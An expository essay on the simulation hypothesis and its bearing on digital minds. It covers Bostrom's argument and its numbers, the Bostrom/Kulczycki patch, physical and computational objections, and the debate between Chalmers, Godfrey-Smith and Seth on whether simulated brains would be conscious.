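# The simulation hypothesis in thinking about digital minds

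## What digital minds and simulated worlds have in common

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the world around us are literally part of a simulation, running on a computer that some civilisation built. Novelists had the idea well before philosophers argued for it. Most of the characters in Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron-3* (1964) live inside a simulation. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known argument for taking the idea seriously, both in an academic journal and in a short version for general readers.

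A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. Researchers who study digital minds ask whether such systems are possible to build, when they might arrive, how many there might be and how people ought to treat them. A conscious person who lives in a simulated world, and whose mind runs on the same computer as that world, would be a digital mind. The simulation hypothesis, in its most discussed form, is that we are such people.

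### The terms

A being has subjective experience, or consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that being, for example to feel pain or see red. Nearly everyone supposes that a thermostat registers the temperature without feeling anything. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a report on expert forecasts, Caviola and Saad (2025) define a digital mind as any computer system with the capacity for subjective experience. This definition includes both simulated brains and AI systems that have this capacity, but not a system that plans, converses and remembers but feels nothing.

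Whole brain emulation might be one way to make a digital mind. As Sandberg (2013) explains in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, engineers would scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They would not necessarily have to understand the intelligence they were copying. It is harder to say how detailed the copy must be. Modeling each neuron and its connections might be enough, or the model might also need to include the movement of ions across cell membranes.

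A simulated person is a conscious person whose mind is part of a computer simulation. Such a person need not be a copy of anybody. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) answers the complaint that no simulation of a brain could be perfect by saying that the simulators only have to produce a way that a human being might have been. Every simulated person is a digital mind, but a conscious AI system that answered customers' letters in our own world would be a digital mind without living in a simulated world. The word "simulated" can mislead, because a simulated storm makes nobody wet, whereas a simulated person, by definition, really feels things. Philosophers dispute whether anything could meet this definition.

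A simulated civilisation could build computers and run its own simulations, so whoever runs our world, if anyone does, might also be simulated. The ground level is the level of reality that is not simulated. Bostrom (2025) calls it the basement in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. In an ancestor simulation, a civilisation simulates its own history, or a variant of it, with conscious inhabitants. The simulators have to supply enough detail for the world to seem real from inside, but they need not track every atom. Bostrom compares this to computer games, which typically draw only what some player can see.

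A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), a critical commentary on Chalmers's book *Reality+*, Chalmers's credence in simulation scenarios is about 25%. Bostrom speaks of a "substantial probability" and mostly declines to give a figure, partly because a figure would look more precise than his opinion is. He also distinguishes the simulation argument from the simulation hypothesis. He argues that at least one of three claims is true: civilisations like ours almost never reach the necessary technology, those that do almost never use it to simulate people like us, or we are almost certainly simulated. Someone can therefore accept the argument but reject the hypothesis that we are simulated.

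### Whether the brain is simulated too

Many people first meet the simulation hypothesis through the film *The Matrix* (1999), but the film gives the wrong picture for thinking about digital minds. Its hero, Neo, believes he is living an ordinary life in a city, while his body lies in a pod and a computer feeds his brain the city's sights and sounds.

Suppose a woman in a simulated world turns her head towards a window. If she has a biological brain, like Neo in *The Matrix*, the commands from her neurons to her neck muscles go to a computer. The computer works out what light would now reach her eyes and sends matching signals to her brain, where neurons process them. If her brain is simulated too, the light, eyes, neurons and neck are all parts of one computation, and no signal leaves the computer.

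In *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an extract from *Reality+* published in Nautilus, Chalmers calls Neo a "biosim", a biological being connected to a simulation from outside. He calls someone whose brain is part of the simulation a "pure sim". He counts both as being in a simulation because both interact with it, receiving sensory inputs from it and affecting it through their actions. One simulated world can contain both, as Neo shares his with Agent Smith, who has no body outside it. In a pure simulation, everything is simulated, including every brain.

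We would be digital minds only in a pure simulation, or as the pure sims in a mixed one. A biosim has a biological brain, which is presumably conscious in the ordinary way even though its sensory inputs come from a simulation. Chalmers therefore uses biosims to argue that nobody can prove they are outside a simulation, which lets him set aside the difficult question of whether machines can be conscious. Someone who is certain that no computer could be conscious can reject the pure version on that ground alone, but this gives her no reason to think that her own brain is not in a vat.

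Bostrom argues for the pure version, in which the brain is simulated along with the world. In *The Simulation Argument* (2003), the short version of his case, he calls the film's scenario ridiculous and proposes one in which "Your brain, too, is merely a part of that simulation." The brain has to be simulated because his argument is statistical. Roughly, if simulated minds like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and nothing in our experience tells us which sort we are, we should think we are probably simulated. Biosims are a poor way to produce such a majority because each one requires a living brain. If a civilisation kept one in every hundred of its brains in vats, a member who knew only that figure would have little reason to worry. To create serious doubt, the civilisation would have to keep and feed a large share of all its brains in vats. The film's motive for doing this, farming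 people for electricity, is a poor one. Godfrey-Smith observes that such farming turns chemical energy into electrical energy, when the hard problem in the power industry is storing electricity as a fuel.

Pure simulations have no such limit. Once the program exists, adding people only takes more computing. Chalmers therefore says that the statistical argument tends to support the pure hypothesis, since pure sims are probably easier to make in large numbers. (In the short term he expects connecting people to simulations to be easier, since we already know how to do that and don't know how to simulate people.) Godfrey-Smith agrees that large numbers would require pure sims, but he sees this as a weakness because he doubts substrate independence, the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. If he is right, we may not be able to make conscious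 software, and without it simulated minds would take so many resources to make that there would be few of them. The two philosophers disagree about the hypothesis but agree that its statistical support depends on whether digital minds are possible.

### Demons, vats and future computers

Philosophers have long asked how we know that the world is as it seems. The most famous version of the question comes from Descartes's *First Meditation* (1641), where he resolves to withhold belief from anything not fully certain. To help himself do this, he imagines a supremely powerful and cunning evil spirit doing all it can to deceive him, so that the sky, the earth, colours and sounds are no more real than dreams.

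The reasoning that later philosophers drew from such cases has a fixed form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out. Applied to a belief about the weather and to the demon, it runs:

1. If I know that it is sunny today, then I know that no demon is deceiving me.
2. I do not know that no demon is deceiving me.
3. Therefore, I do not know that it is sunny today.

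Any scenario can replace the demon if, in that scenario, I could still hold my belief but would not know it to be true. Dreaming is one candidate. The usual modern choice is a bodiless brain in a vat, whose nerve receptors a supercomputer stimulates just as a body would. The vat may have replaced the demon because a demon's powers are unexplained, while a computer wired to nerves is a more familiar kind of thing. The vat plays the same role in the argument, and nobody has to show that such brains exist or ever will.

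Probability does not appear in the three lines above. The argument works even if the demon has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, provided I cannot rule it out. A person can therefore accept the whole argument and still plan for tomorrow as before. Descartes still regarded his ordinary opinions as "highly probable" and thought it much more rational to believe them than to deny them. He pretended they were false to counteract habit, and said he was concerned for the moment with knowledge, not action.

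Bostrom denies that his argument belongs to this family. It starts from the world as we believe it to be, including what physics and engineering suggest about the computers a mature civilisation could build, and concludes that we should revise some of our beliefs. It does not start from doubt and demand a reason to lift it. The premises about technology are empirical and could turn out false, and the conclusion is stronger than "we cannot be certain". Bostrom illustrates the difference by supposing that an infinite universe contains a few brains in vats. We should then perhaps give more than zero credence to being one of them. But we have no ground for serious doubt so long as they are rare compared with brains in skulls and we have no special evidence about our own case, whereas Bostrom claims that simulated people may not be rare.

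Someone who dismisses the demon therefore cannot dismiss the simulation hypothesis in the same way, but has to dispute one of its premises. Godfrey-Smith accepts this description of the argument and holds its defenders to it. We are supposed to doubt our situation, he writes, because "our own picture of things tells us to". That picture then has to include the details, and he thinks it includes few. He asks why anyone would run such simulations in large numbers. If they are for research, he asks why someone would simulate a whole world and not a small piece of it for a short time. If they are for recreation, he finds that the recreation looks sadistic. Each time a defender answers "who knows?", the argument becomes more like the old kind of scepticism, in which something strange might always be going on.

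Chalmers gives a fair answer to the question of why anyone would simulate a universe. People already run simulations for science, engineering and prediction, and beings who could easily simulate whole universes would have the same reasons. This is a guess about unknown beings, but it rests on known behaviour. In his numerical example, a doubter might give 10% credence to the claim that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and 10% to the claim that unsimulated beings will make many of them. If the two claims are independent, the doubter is left with 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated. The figures are illustrative and independence is an assumption, but nobody can do even this kind of calculation for Descartes's demon, because nothing in our ordinary picture of the world bears on how many demons there are.

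It is also doubtful that living in a simulation would make most of our beliefs false, the way the older scenarios are meant to. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) argues that a person who has always lived in a simulated world is right to think that she has a body and is sitting at a desk. She is wrong about what desks are ultimately made of, or has never considered it. We already learned from physics that solid objects consist of particles that behave in unfamiliar ways, and we did not conclude that there are no desks. Discovering that the particles rest on computation would be one more step of the same sort. Chalmers applies this argument to the brain in a vat as well. Godfrey-Smith does not take a side, but remarks that the hypothesis would be very surprising either way, since hidden and powerful agents would control our lives.

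### What a forecaster of digital minds has already granted

Anyone who accepts that conscious minds can run on computers, and may one day do so in great numbers, accepts much of what the simulation argument needs. Bostrom's essay starts from the ideas that a mind could in principle run on silicon and that an advanced civilisation could run astronomical numbers of such minds. The argument also requires that the simulated people have experiences like ours, and that we count ourselves in the same group as them when we reason from the numbers, so a future full of conscious AI systems whose lives are nothing like ours would not be enough. The simulation hypothesis is still relevant to a forecaster who expects billions of digital minds, because if it is true, digital minds already exist and the forecaster is one of them. In their 2025 survey, Caviola and Saad therefore told experts to consider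 only digital minds that our own Earth-originating civilisation creates.

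## Bostrom's argument and its numbers

Bostrom's paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) centres on one line of arithmetic. He assumes that a computer could be conscious, estimates how many human histories a future civilisation could simulate, and works out from this what share of people would be simulated. He then adds a rule for turning that share into a credence that one is simulated.

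### The cost of simulating every human mind

Bostrom assumes that a computer would have subjective experience if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. This is a modest form of substrate independence, weaker than the claim that anything that behaves like a person is conscious. It allows that growth factors and other chemicals may also affect experience, but only by affecting the computation. Bostrom takes the assumption as given, though philosophers dispute even this modest version.

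He estimates the computing needs of a brain in two ways. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers had already copied, the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, and scaled its cost up to the whole brain. That gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Counting the brain's synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Supplying the senses adds almost nothing, since they take in only about 10⁸ bits per second. For the whole mental history of humankind, Bostrom multiplies the cost per second by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and puts the result at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His factors actually multiply out to about ten times that, but nothing in the argument turns on it.)

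Bostrom uses an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. The estimate assumes only designs whose principles engineers already understand. By his figures, the computer could simulate all of human mental history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. Correcting the multiplication raises this to about fifteen millionths.

These are rough guesses, but the margin is wide. If a brain needed a hundred million times more computing than the higher estimate, the planet-sized machine could still simulate all of human history in under half an hour. A civilisation that could build one such computer could presumably build many and run them for a long time. Bostrom therefore concludes that a "posthuman" civilisation, meaning a technologically mature one with most of the technologies that known physics allows, could run enormous numbers of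 ancestor simulations on a tiny part of its resources.

### From computing power to a share of people

Let f be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach technological maturity, and let N be the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. For every unsimulated history there are then, on average, fN simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the share of people like us who are simulated is

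fN / (fN + 1)

Some mature civilisations may have no interest in ancestor simulations, so N is the fraction that are interested multiplied by the number each interested civilisation runs. Suppose 1% of civilisations reach maturity, 1% of those are interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. Then N is 10,000, fN is 100, and the share is 100/101, or about 99%. The table shows the share for other inputs.

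| Reach maturity | Of those, interested | Simulations by each interested civilisation | fN | Share of people simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 million | 100 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 trillion | 10,000 | 99.99% |

A million histories is a cautious figure, because the planet-sized computer could simulate that many in about fifteen seconds, even on the higher estimate of the computation each brain requires. The more simulations there are, the smaller the other two fractions have to be to keep the simulated share low. At least one of Bostrom's three claims must therefore be true: the fraction of civilisations that mature is close to zero, the fraction of mature civilisations interested in running simulations is close to zero, or the share of people like us who are simulated is close to one. The third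 claim is the high ratio, meaning that simulated people in a position like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.

### From a share to a credence

Someone who knew that 99% of people were simulated would still need a reason to apply the figure to herself. Bostrom's reason is what he calls a bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of all people with humanlike experiences are simulated, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, your credence that you are simulated should be x.

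Bostrom defends his indifference principle with an example from genetics. Suppose that 30% of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and that it has no effect anyone could notice without a laboratory test. A person who has not taken the test should have a credence of 30% that she carries it. The carriers have different minds and lives, but this doesn't matter because nothing in those lives is connected with the sequence. Bostrom also points out that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins.

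The indifference principle applies only to the question of which person you are in a population whose make-up you know. It can't be used to estimate how likely anyone is to ever run a simulation. Bostrom uses this limit to distinguish his argument from the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that humanity will probably not last long. The doomsday argument requires us to reason as if we were drawn at random from all the people who will ever live, even though we know which century we live in. The indifference principle applies only when we lack such knowledge.

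The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts every step of the argument except the indifference principle. He distinguishes four ways to read the principle and concludes that none of them supports the argument, while Bostrom replies that Weatherson has misinterpreted it. A more popular objection, which took up much of Bostrom's 2019 conversation with the podcast host Joe Rogan, is that we may live before anyone has built the simulations. In his FAQ, Bostrom answers that the simulated people also seem to themselves to live before any simulations, so if everybody guesses that they belong to an early generation, almost everybody is wrong. This is a good answer for someone who already accepts that the simulations will exist at some time, but it gives no reason to accept that.

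The formula also works only if the world is finite. If the universe contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated people, the ratio between them is undefined. Bostrom suggests using densities instead. One draws a sphere around the ground-level location of the computer running our simulation, finds the share of observations inside the sphere that are of a given type, and sees what value that share approaches as the sphere grows.

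### The gap in the formula

The formula is valid only if the civilisations that run simulations had, on average, about as many people before reaching maturity as those that do not. Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki pointed out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011) that nothing in the original paper guarantees this.

A case like theirs, with ten civilisations, shows the problem. Nine of them reach maturity after 100 billion people have lived in each, and each of the nine then simulates its early history 1,000 times. The tenth never matures, but it lasts so long that 100 million billion people live in it. With f at 0.9 and N at 1,000, the formula gives 99.9% as the share of people who are simulated. A head count gives less than 1%, because almost everyone lives in the tenth civilisation. All three of Bostrom's claims are false in this case, because most civilisations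 mature, all the mature ones run simulations, and almost nobody is simulated.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. One is to assume that early populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. They illustrate this with a factor of a million, the same factor as in the case above. To have a million times as many people as the roughly 100 billion who have lived on Earth, a civilisation would have to keep a population of 20 billion for about 100 million years without dying out or reaching maturity. They reasonably find that hard to believe. But a factor of a million is harmless only if the number of simulations is much larger still. The argument fails with 1,000 simulations per civilisation, as we just saw, but easily succeeds with a trillion. So this repair depends heavily on the estimates of computing power.

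The other repair uses what we know about our own place in history. We can rank everyone by how close they were born to the date when somebody built the first one-megahertz processor. Suppose your rank is one billion. Any history that leads to ancestor simulations presumably contains such a processor and at least a billion births, so it contains exactly one person with your rank. A civilisation that lasts 100 million years also contains at most one. If we count only people with this rank, the ten civilisations above contribute at most ten unsimulated people and 9,000 simulated ones, and the simulated share is back to 99.9%.

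This works by changing the reference class, the group of people among whom one counts oneself. I would compare myself with people at my own stage of history rather than with everybody who lives before maturity. This fits the indifference principle better than the assumption about populations does, because under that principle we should use what we know about ourselves. It would fail if we knew something else that marked us as unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine having grounds to think that every simulating civilisation starts running simulations within a year of its first one-megahertz processor, and shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants take longer to start their own. We have had such processors for decades without starting, so we would then have evidence that we are not in a simulation.

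Their appendix also replaces the original's vague terms with numbers. In the version they prove, at least one of three claims is true: 99% or more of people are simulated, no more than about 1% of mature civilisations run simulations on a large scale, or about 99% of civilisations never mature. These thresholds are much milder than phrases like "almost certainly" and "extremely small" suggest. All three claims are true in the first row of the table, where 1% of civilisations mature, 1% of those are interested and 99% of people are simulated. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, a manuscript whose author tried to put both repairs into formal logic, argues that both contain errors and that the corrected versions are much less impressive than they first appear, partly because the vague words of magnitude mislead. The complaint about the words is fair, since readers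 have to put in numbers to see how much the argument constrains them.

### Why the argument leaves the question open

The formula only rules out a combination of beliefs and contains no information about how many civilisations mature or what they want. In Bostrom's summary, unless we are now simulated, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation. Someone confident that we are not simulated can keep that view by giving up the expectation that civilisations like ours mature and run such simulations in large numbers. Bostrom says we lack grounds for eliminating any of the three claims.

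Evidence can shift credence among the three claims. If we found that some hazard destroys practically every civilisation before it matures, the first claim would become more probable and the other two less. The second claim, that mature civilisations are not interested in simulating their ancestors, requires nearly all of them to converge on not doing so. They might all enforce a ban on moral grounds, or their members might lose the desire. Bostrom suggests that beings far more intelligent than us might learn nothing from such simulations, and might get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly.

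Civilisations might also abstain out of prudence. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, discusses the idea that civilisations would refrain from running simulations because doing so risks having their own world switched off, if that world is itself a simulation. Bostrom objects that a tiny fraction of exceptions would defeat this conclusion, and the formula supports his objection. If 1% of civilisations reach maturity and each one that runs simulations runs a million, 9,999 out of every 10,000 mature civilisations could abstain and half of all people like us would still be simulated.

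Bostrom's own credence in the simulation hypothesis has no single published value. In the 2003 paper, he wrote that it seemed sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly" between the three claims, which readers have taken to mean about a third for each. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to him a probability on the order of 20%, citing something he wrote in 2005. By 2025 he spoke only of a "substantial probability". These estimates are judgements about what civilisations do, not results of the formula, and he thinks the evidence for such judgements is weak. The figure of a third also depends on treating the claims as mutually exclusive, although more than one of them can be true.

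### Whether anyone could afford to simulate a world

Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed for a simulation covers brains and almost nothing else. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Franco Vazza (2025), an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, calculates what it would take to simulate the physical world that those brains observe, and concludes that it is impossible. He starts from the holographic principle, an idea from the physics of black holes that limits the information in any region to roughly one bit for each patch of its surface about 10⁻³³ centimetres across, the Planck length. Thermodynamics then sets a minimum on the energy needed to handle that information, since erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT log 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

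Simulating the whole visible universe in full detail would take about 10³⁰ times more energy than the visible universe contains. For the Earth alone, just loading the data would take about as much energy as all the stars of a globular cluster would release if their mass were converted to energy, and every step of the simulation would take a similar amount again.

Vazza then allows a coarser Earth, one only as fine-grained as experiments have probed. He takes the limit from the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded. Such particles pass right through the planet, and their wavelength is about 10⁻²¹ centimetres. Storing an Earth at this resolution would need only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. The obstacle is speed, because the simulation would have to update every 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole working as a computer, the fastest device that physics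 seems to permit, would take more than a million years to produce one second of simulated time. (Vazza prints 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds he derives come to about 1.3 million.)

Vazza's figures imply that simulating the coarse Earth takes about 10⁸² operations per simulated second. By Bostrom's higher estimate, simulating the brains of all eight billion people now alive takes about 10²⁷. The two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 10⁵⁵, almost entirely because Vazza's includes rock, water and air that nobody is examining.

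Bostrom had already written in 2003 that simulating the universe down to the quantum level is obviously infeasible without radically new physics. His simulators leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. If someone notices an error, they edit that person's memories, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. In his FAQ, he says that critics such as Vazza, who assume a fully comprehensive simulation, miss the point. He adds that even if comprehensive simulations were possible, we would be unlikely to live in one, since the same resources could run vastly more simulations that are less detailed.

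Vazza does consider something close to this. In the conclusion of the published article, he grants that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating a single brain that hallucinates everything else in detail. But if many people share a world, he argues, their experiences have to agree, and as soon as they do experiments this "quickly escalates" into a model of the Earth at very small scales. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the article in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. A post announcing the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, objects that Vazza asserts this escalation without arguing for it. A shared world has to be consistent where people examine it, and that does not require computing the rest.

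The objection seems right about neutrinos. Physicists see only a record of flashes in a detector, and producing a believable record would be much less work for simulators than tracking the particle through the Earth. Elsewhere in the article, Vazza allows that simulators could feed fake data to astronomers with a modest amount of computing, but he does not explain why they could not do the same for neutrino detectors.

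But the reply requires records that different teams make years apart to fit together, along with every later analysis of them, and neither side has estimated how much computation this would take. Editing memories would solve the problem, but then no observation could count against the hypothesis. Bostrom also admits an exception to rendering on demand. When people build devices that exploit unobserved microscopic processes and then check the results, the simulators have to get those processes right. Computers are his main example, and he expects that they would have to be simulated down to single logic elements. As simulated people build more and faster machines, this might eventually take more computation than simulating their brains. It would take still more if they used the machines to run their own simulations, and Bostrom thinks the simulators could then limit the computing or end the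 simulated civilisation.

Vazza restricts his result to simulators whose physics is the same as ours. When he sampled a million imaginary universes with different values for constants such as the speed of light, he found many combinations that would permit a coarse simulation of the Earth. His assumption is fair against the version of Bostrom's argument that uses a planet-sized computer, because that computer also obeys our physics. However, he is wrong about what the simulators would have to compute.

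### Arguments from what computers cannot do

Some physical systems seem too hard for any classical (non-quantum) computer to simulate. A 2017 paper by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin identified one connected with the quantum Hall effect, an electrical phenomenon in very thin materials, where the difficulty grows exponentially with the size of the system. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced civilisations, mentions the result as possible evidence against a simulation run on a classical computer. The review adds that if nature systematically avoided such intractable states, this might instead be evidence for one. Bostrom answers that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the laboratory readings. Faking would be harder if simulated people built a quantum computer and used it to factor a very large number, since anyone can check factors by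 multiplying them. The simulators would then have to find the factors, which they should be able to do if they had quantum computers themselves.

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue from mathematical logic for a more sweeping conclusion, that the universe cannot be a simulation. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They take some of these statements to be physical facts, such as those about the exact internal states of black holes. They infer that no algorithm could generate all the truths of physics, and therefore that no simulation could, since every simulation is an algorithm.

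Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse proving things about a process with running it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, yet a computer can always work out the next step. Undecidable statements would stop a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next required settling them, and nobody has found a physical process that requires this. Redden's reply defeats the argument as it stands. Bostrom could also reply that an ancestor simulation leaves out the inner states of black holes.

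Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He starts from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which he formulates as the supposition that a computer with enough memory and enough information about the present could calculate the future value of anything we can measure. If the thesis is true, no experiment could rule out that our universe is the output of a program. Wolpert also proves that a universe which obeys the thesis and contains a general-purpose computer could simulate itself. But he considers only what is mathematically possible, not whether anyone could build such a computer, so his proofs do not address Vazza's objection.

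Rendering on demand does not help if brains cannot be simulated, because they are the one component that Bostrom's simulators must compute in full. Faizal and colleagues cite the proposal, associated with the physicist Roger Penrose, that human understanding draws on a non-algorithmic process in quantum physics. If that were true, no program could reproduce a human mind, and Bostrom's argument would fail at its first assumption. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the common inference that a computer could therefore simulate a brain. Even if that rejection is sound, it removes one argument that brains can be simulated and does not show that simulating them is impossible. Bostrom's argument also does not require perfect simulation, since his simulators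 do not have to match any brain particle for particle.

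## Whether simulated people would be conscious

Bostrom assumes that a computer that reproduced everything a brain does would feel something, but it might feel nothing. Chalmers gives his own version of the argument in *Reality+* (2022) and treats this assumption as one more claim that a reader may reject.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, gives the argument in three lines, which amount to this:

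1. Unless there is a sim blocker, most humanlike beings are simulated.
2. If most humanlike beings are simulated, we probably are too.
3. Therefore, unless there is a sim blocker, we are probably simulated.

A humanlike being is roughly one with the same sorts of conscious experiences as ours. A sim blocker is anything that would keep humanlike beings in simulated worlds from greatly outnumbering those in unsimulated ones. Chalmers lists six:

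- Unsimulated beings die out before they can make simulated people.
- They choose not to make them.
- Intelligent simulated beings are impossible.
- Conscious simulated beings are impossible.
- Simulators avoid making their simulated beings conscious.
- Simulated people take too much computing power.

Only the first two are in Bostrom's conclusion. He treats consciousness and computing power as assumptions. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers calls this division fairly arbitrary, especially for an assumption as open to doubt as substrate independence. He also adds two blockers. Mature civilisations might produce more unsimulated than simulated people with experiences like ours, for example by re-enacting their history with living people on other planets. Or we might be the only humanlike beings in the galaxy and happen never to make simulated ones. This second blocker would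 require only one civilisation to die out or decide against making them, whereas Bostrom's first two claims are about nearly all civilisations.

Chalmers sorts the blockers into two groups, which leaves three options: we are simulated, humanlike simulated people are impossible, or they are possible but few civilisations make them. He thinks we should be highly confident that one of the three is true. This is weaker than saying that either a blocker exists or we should be confident that we are simulated. There might be no blocker and no way for us to find that out, in which case we should stay unsure whether we are simulated.

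Chalmers's own credence in the book is "at least 25 percent or so" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2025, *Simulation Scenarios*). He explained the figure in the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*. He gives at least 50% to the claim that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and at least 50% to the claim that, if they are possible, someone will make many of them. Multiplying the two gives at least 25%. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Virtual reality, simulation theory, consciousness, and identity (with David Chalmers)* (2023), he told listeners not to take the number too seriously.

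### Replacing neurons one at a time

The main argument that a simulated brain would be conscious relies on a principle that Chalmers (1995) defends in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. It includes how many parts there are, what states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the others and on the inputs, but not what the parts are made of.

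Chalmers begins by supposing that the principle is false. A silicon machine, which he calls Robot, has exactly the organisation of a certain person's brain and feels nothing. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny devices on the chip convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the results back, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
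2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, connects the two chips directly, and continues until only chips are left. The organisation never changes, so the behaviour never changes either. The end product is a copy of Robot.
3. The person was conscious at the start and the copy of Robot is not. Somewhere along the way, experience must either have vanished in one step or faded gradually.
4. If it vanished in one step, swapping a single neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
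5. If it faded, there is someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game. He sees the players' bright red uniforms as a tepid pink and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But he says, and believes, that the colours are vivid and the noise is too loud. He is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe. It is more plausible that experience never changed, and that Robot is conscious after all.

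Patients with blindness denial, who insist that they can see, do make mistakes as large as Joe's. Chalmers answers that the way these patients form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as he ever did. The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which someone in Joe's position knows that he is going blind and is horrified to hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers asks where in the brain this horror could be, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and nothing else in the system could correspond to a new belief.

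That answers Searle's example of the patient, but an objection from the philosopher Ned Block is more difficult to answer. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the material already expects it to change as the neurons are replaced, and a person's experience can change without the person noticing. Chalmers's second thought experiment makes this harder to accept. Suppose a silicon circuit would produce an experience of blue where the person's own neurons produce red. A surgeon installs the circuit as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue and back again, but the person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention. Chalmers adds that the molecular details of our own neurons change all the time, so if such details mattered, our experiences might be changing unnoticed right now. A determined opponent can accept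 even this, and Chalmers offers the argument as one about plausibility, not as a proof.

The argument so far covers a machine with one chip for each neuron, but a simulated person would be a large store of numbers that processors read and update. To connect the two cases, Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, each passing on the right signals. They then take on one another's tasks, keeping written records of the state of each component, until one of them does all the work. Chalmers says that if the causal organisation survives these changes, so does the experience, even though the organisation now exists among marks on paper. The experience would belong to the whole system, not to the tiny person who runs it. Many people who would grant that a silicon brain is conscious will hesitate to accept this step.

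### What brains do besides pass signals

Godfrey-Smith doubts the argument from the second step on. He follows the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, who thinks that two kinds of process matter to experience. One is the spike, the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals to others. The other is a slower, rhythmic movement of ions across the membranes of many cells, too weak to set off a spike but strong enough for electrodes on the scalp to pick up. These oscillations make a neuron more or less ready to fire, and firing alters the oscillations. A neuron may act as part of one group of cells if it fires at one moment, and as part of another if it fires slightly later. Godfrey-Smith regards this as more than a conceivable possibility and says he would bet that brains work this way.

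If he is right, replacing neurons changes what a person does. At first the difference is a millisecond in timing or a millimetre in a hand movement, and it grows as the surgeon replaces more neurons. The puzzle about Joe depended on his behaviour staying exactly the same while his experience faded, so it doesn't arise if both change.

Chalmers replies that brains are noisy. Any neuron could have fired a femtosecond later than it did, and the person would still have behaved sensibly. A replacement therefore only has to keep its timing within the range of the noise, and the resulting behaviour only has to be humanlike, without reports of fading experiences. This is a good answer to a demand for perfect copies, but Godfrey-Smith says in his rejoinder that he was attacking the idea of a perfect simulation as a reason to believe in substrate independence, not demanding perfect copies. Relaxing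 the standard also weakens Chalmers's argument that the brain had no room for the horror of Searle's patient, because that argument relied on the new system matching the old one exactly, and an approximate match leaves some room.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed the biological view furthest. His essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, and his journal article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* makes the case in detail. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. That takes energy, because the machine has to keep correcting errors. Brains use so little energy that Seth thinks they cannot be working this way. If they compute at all, their computations probably depend on the particular tissue that carries them out, and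 nobody could copy them to anything else.

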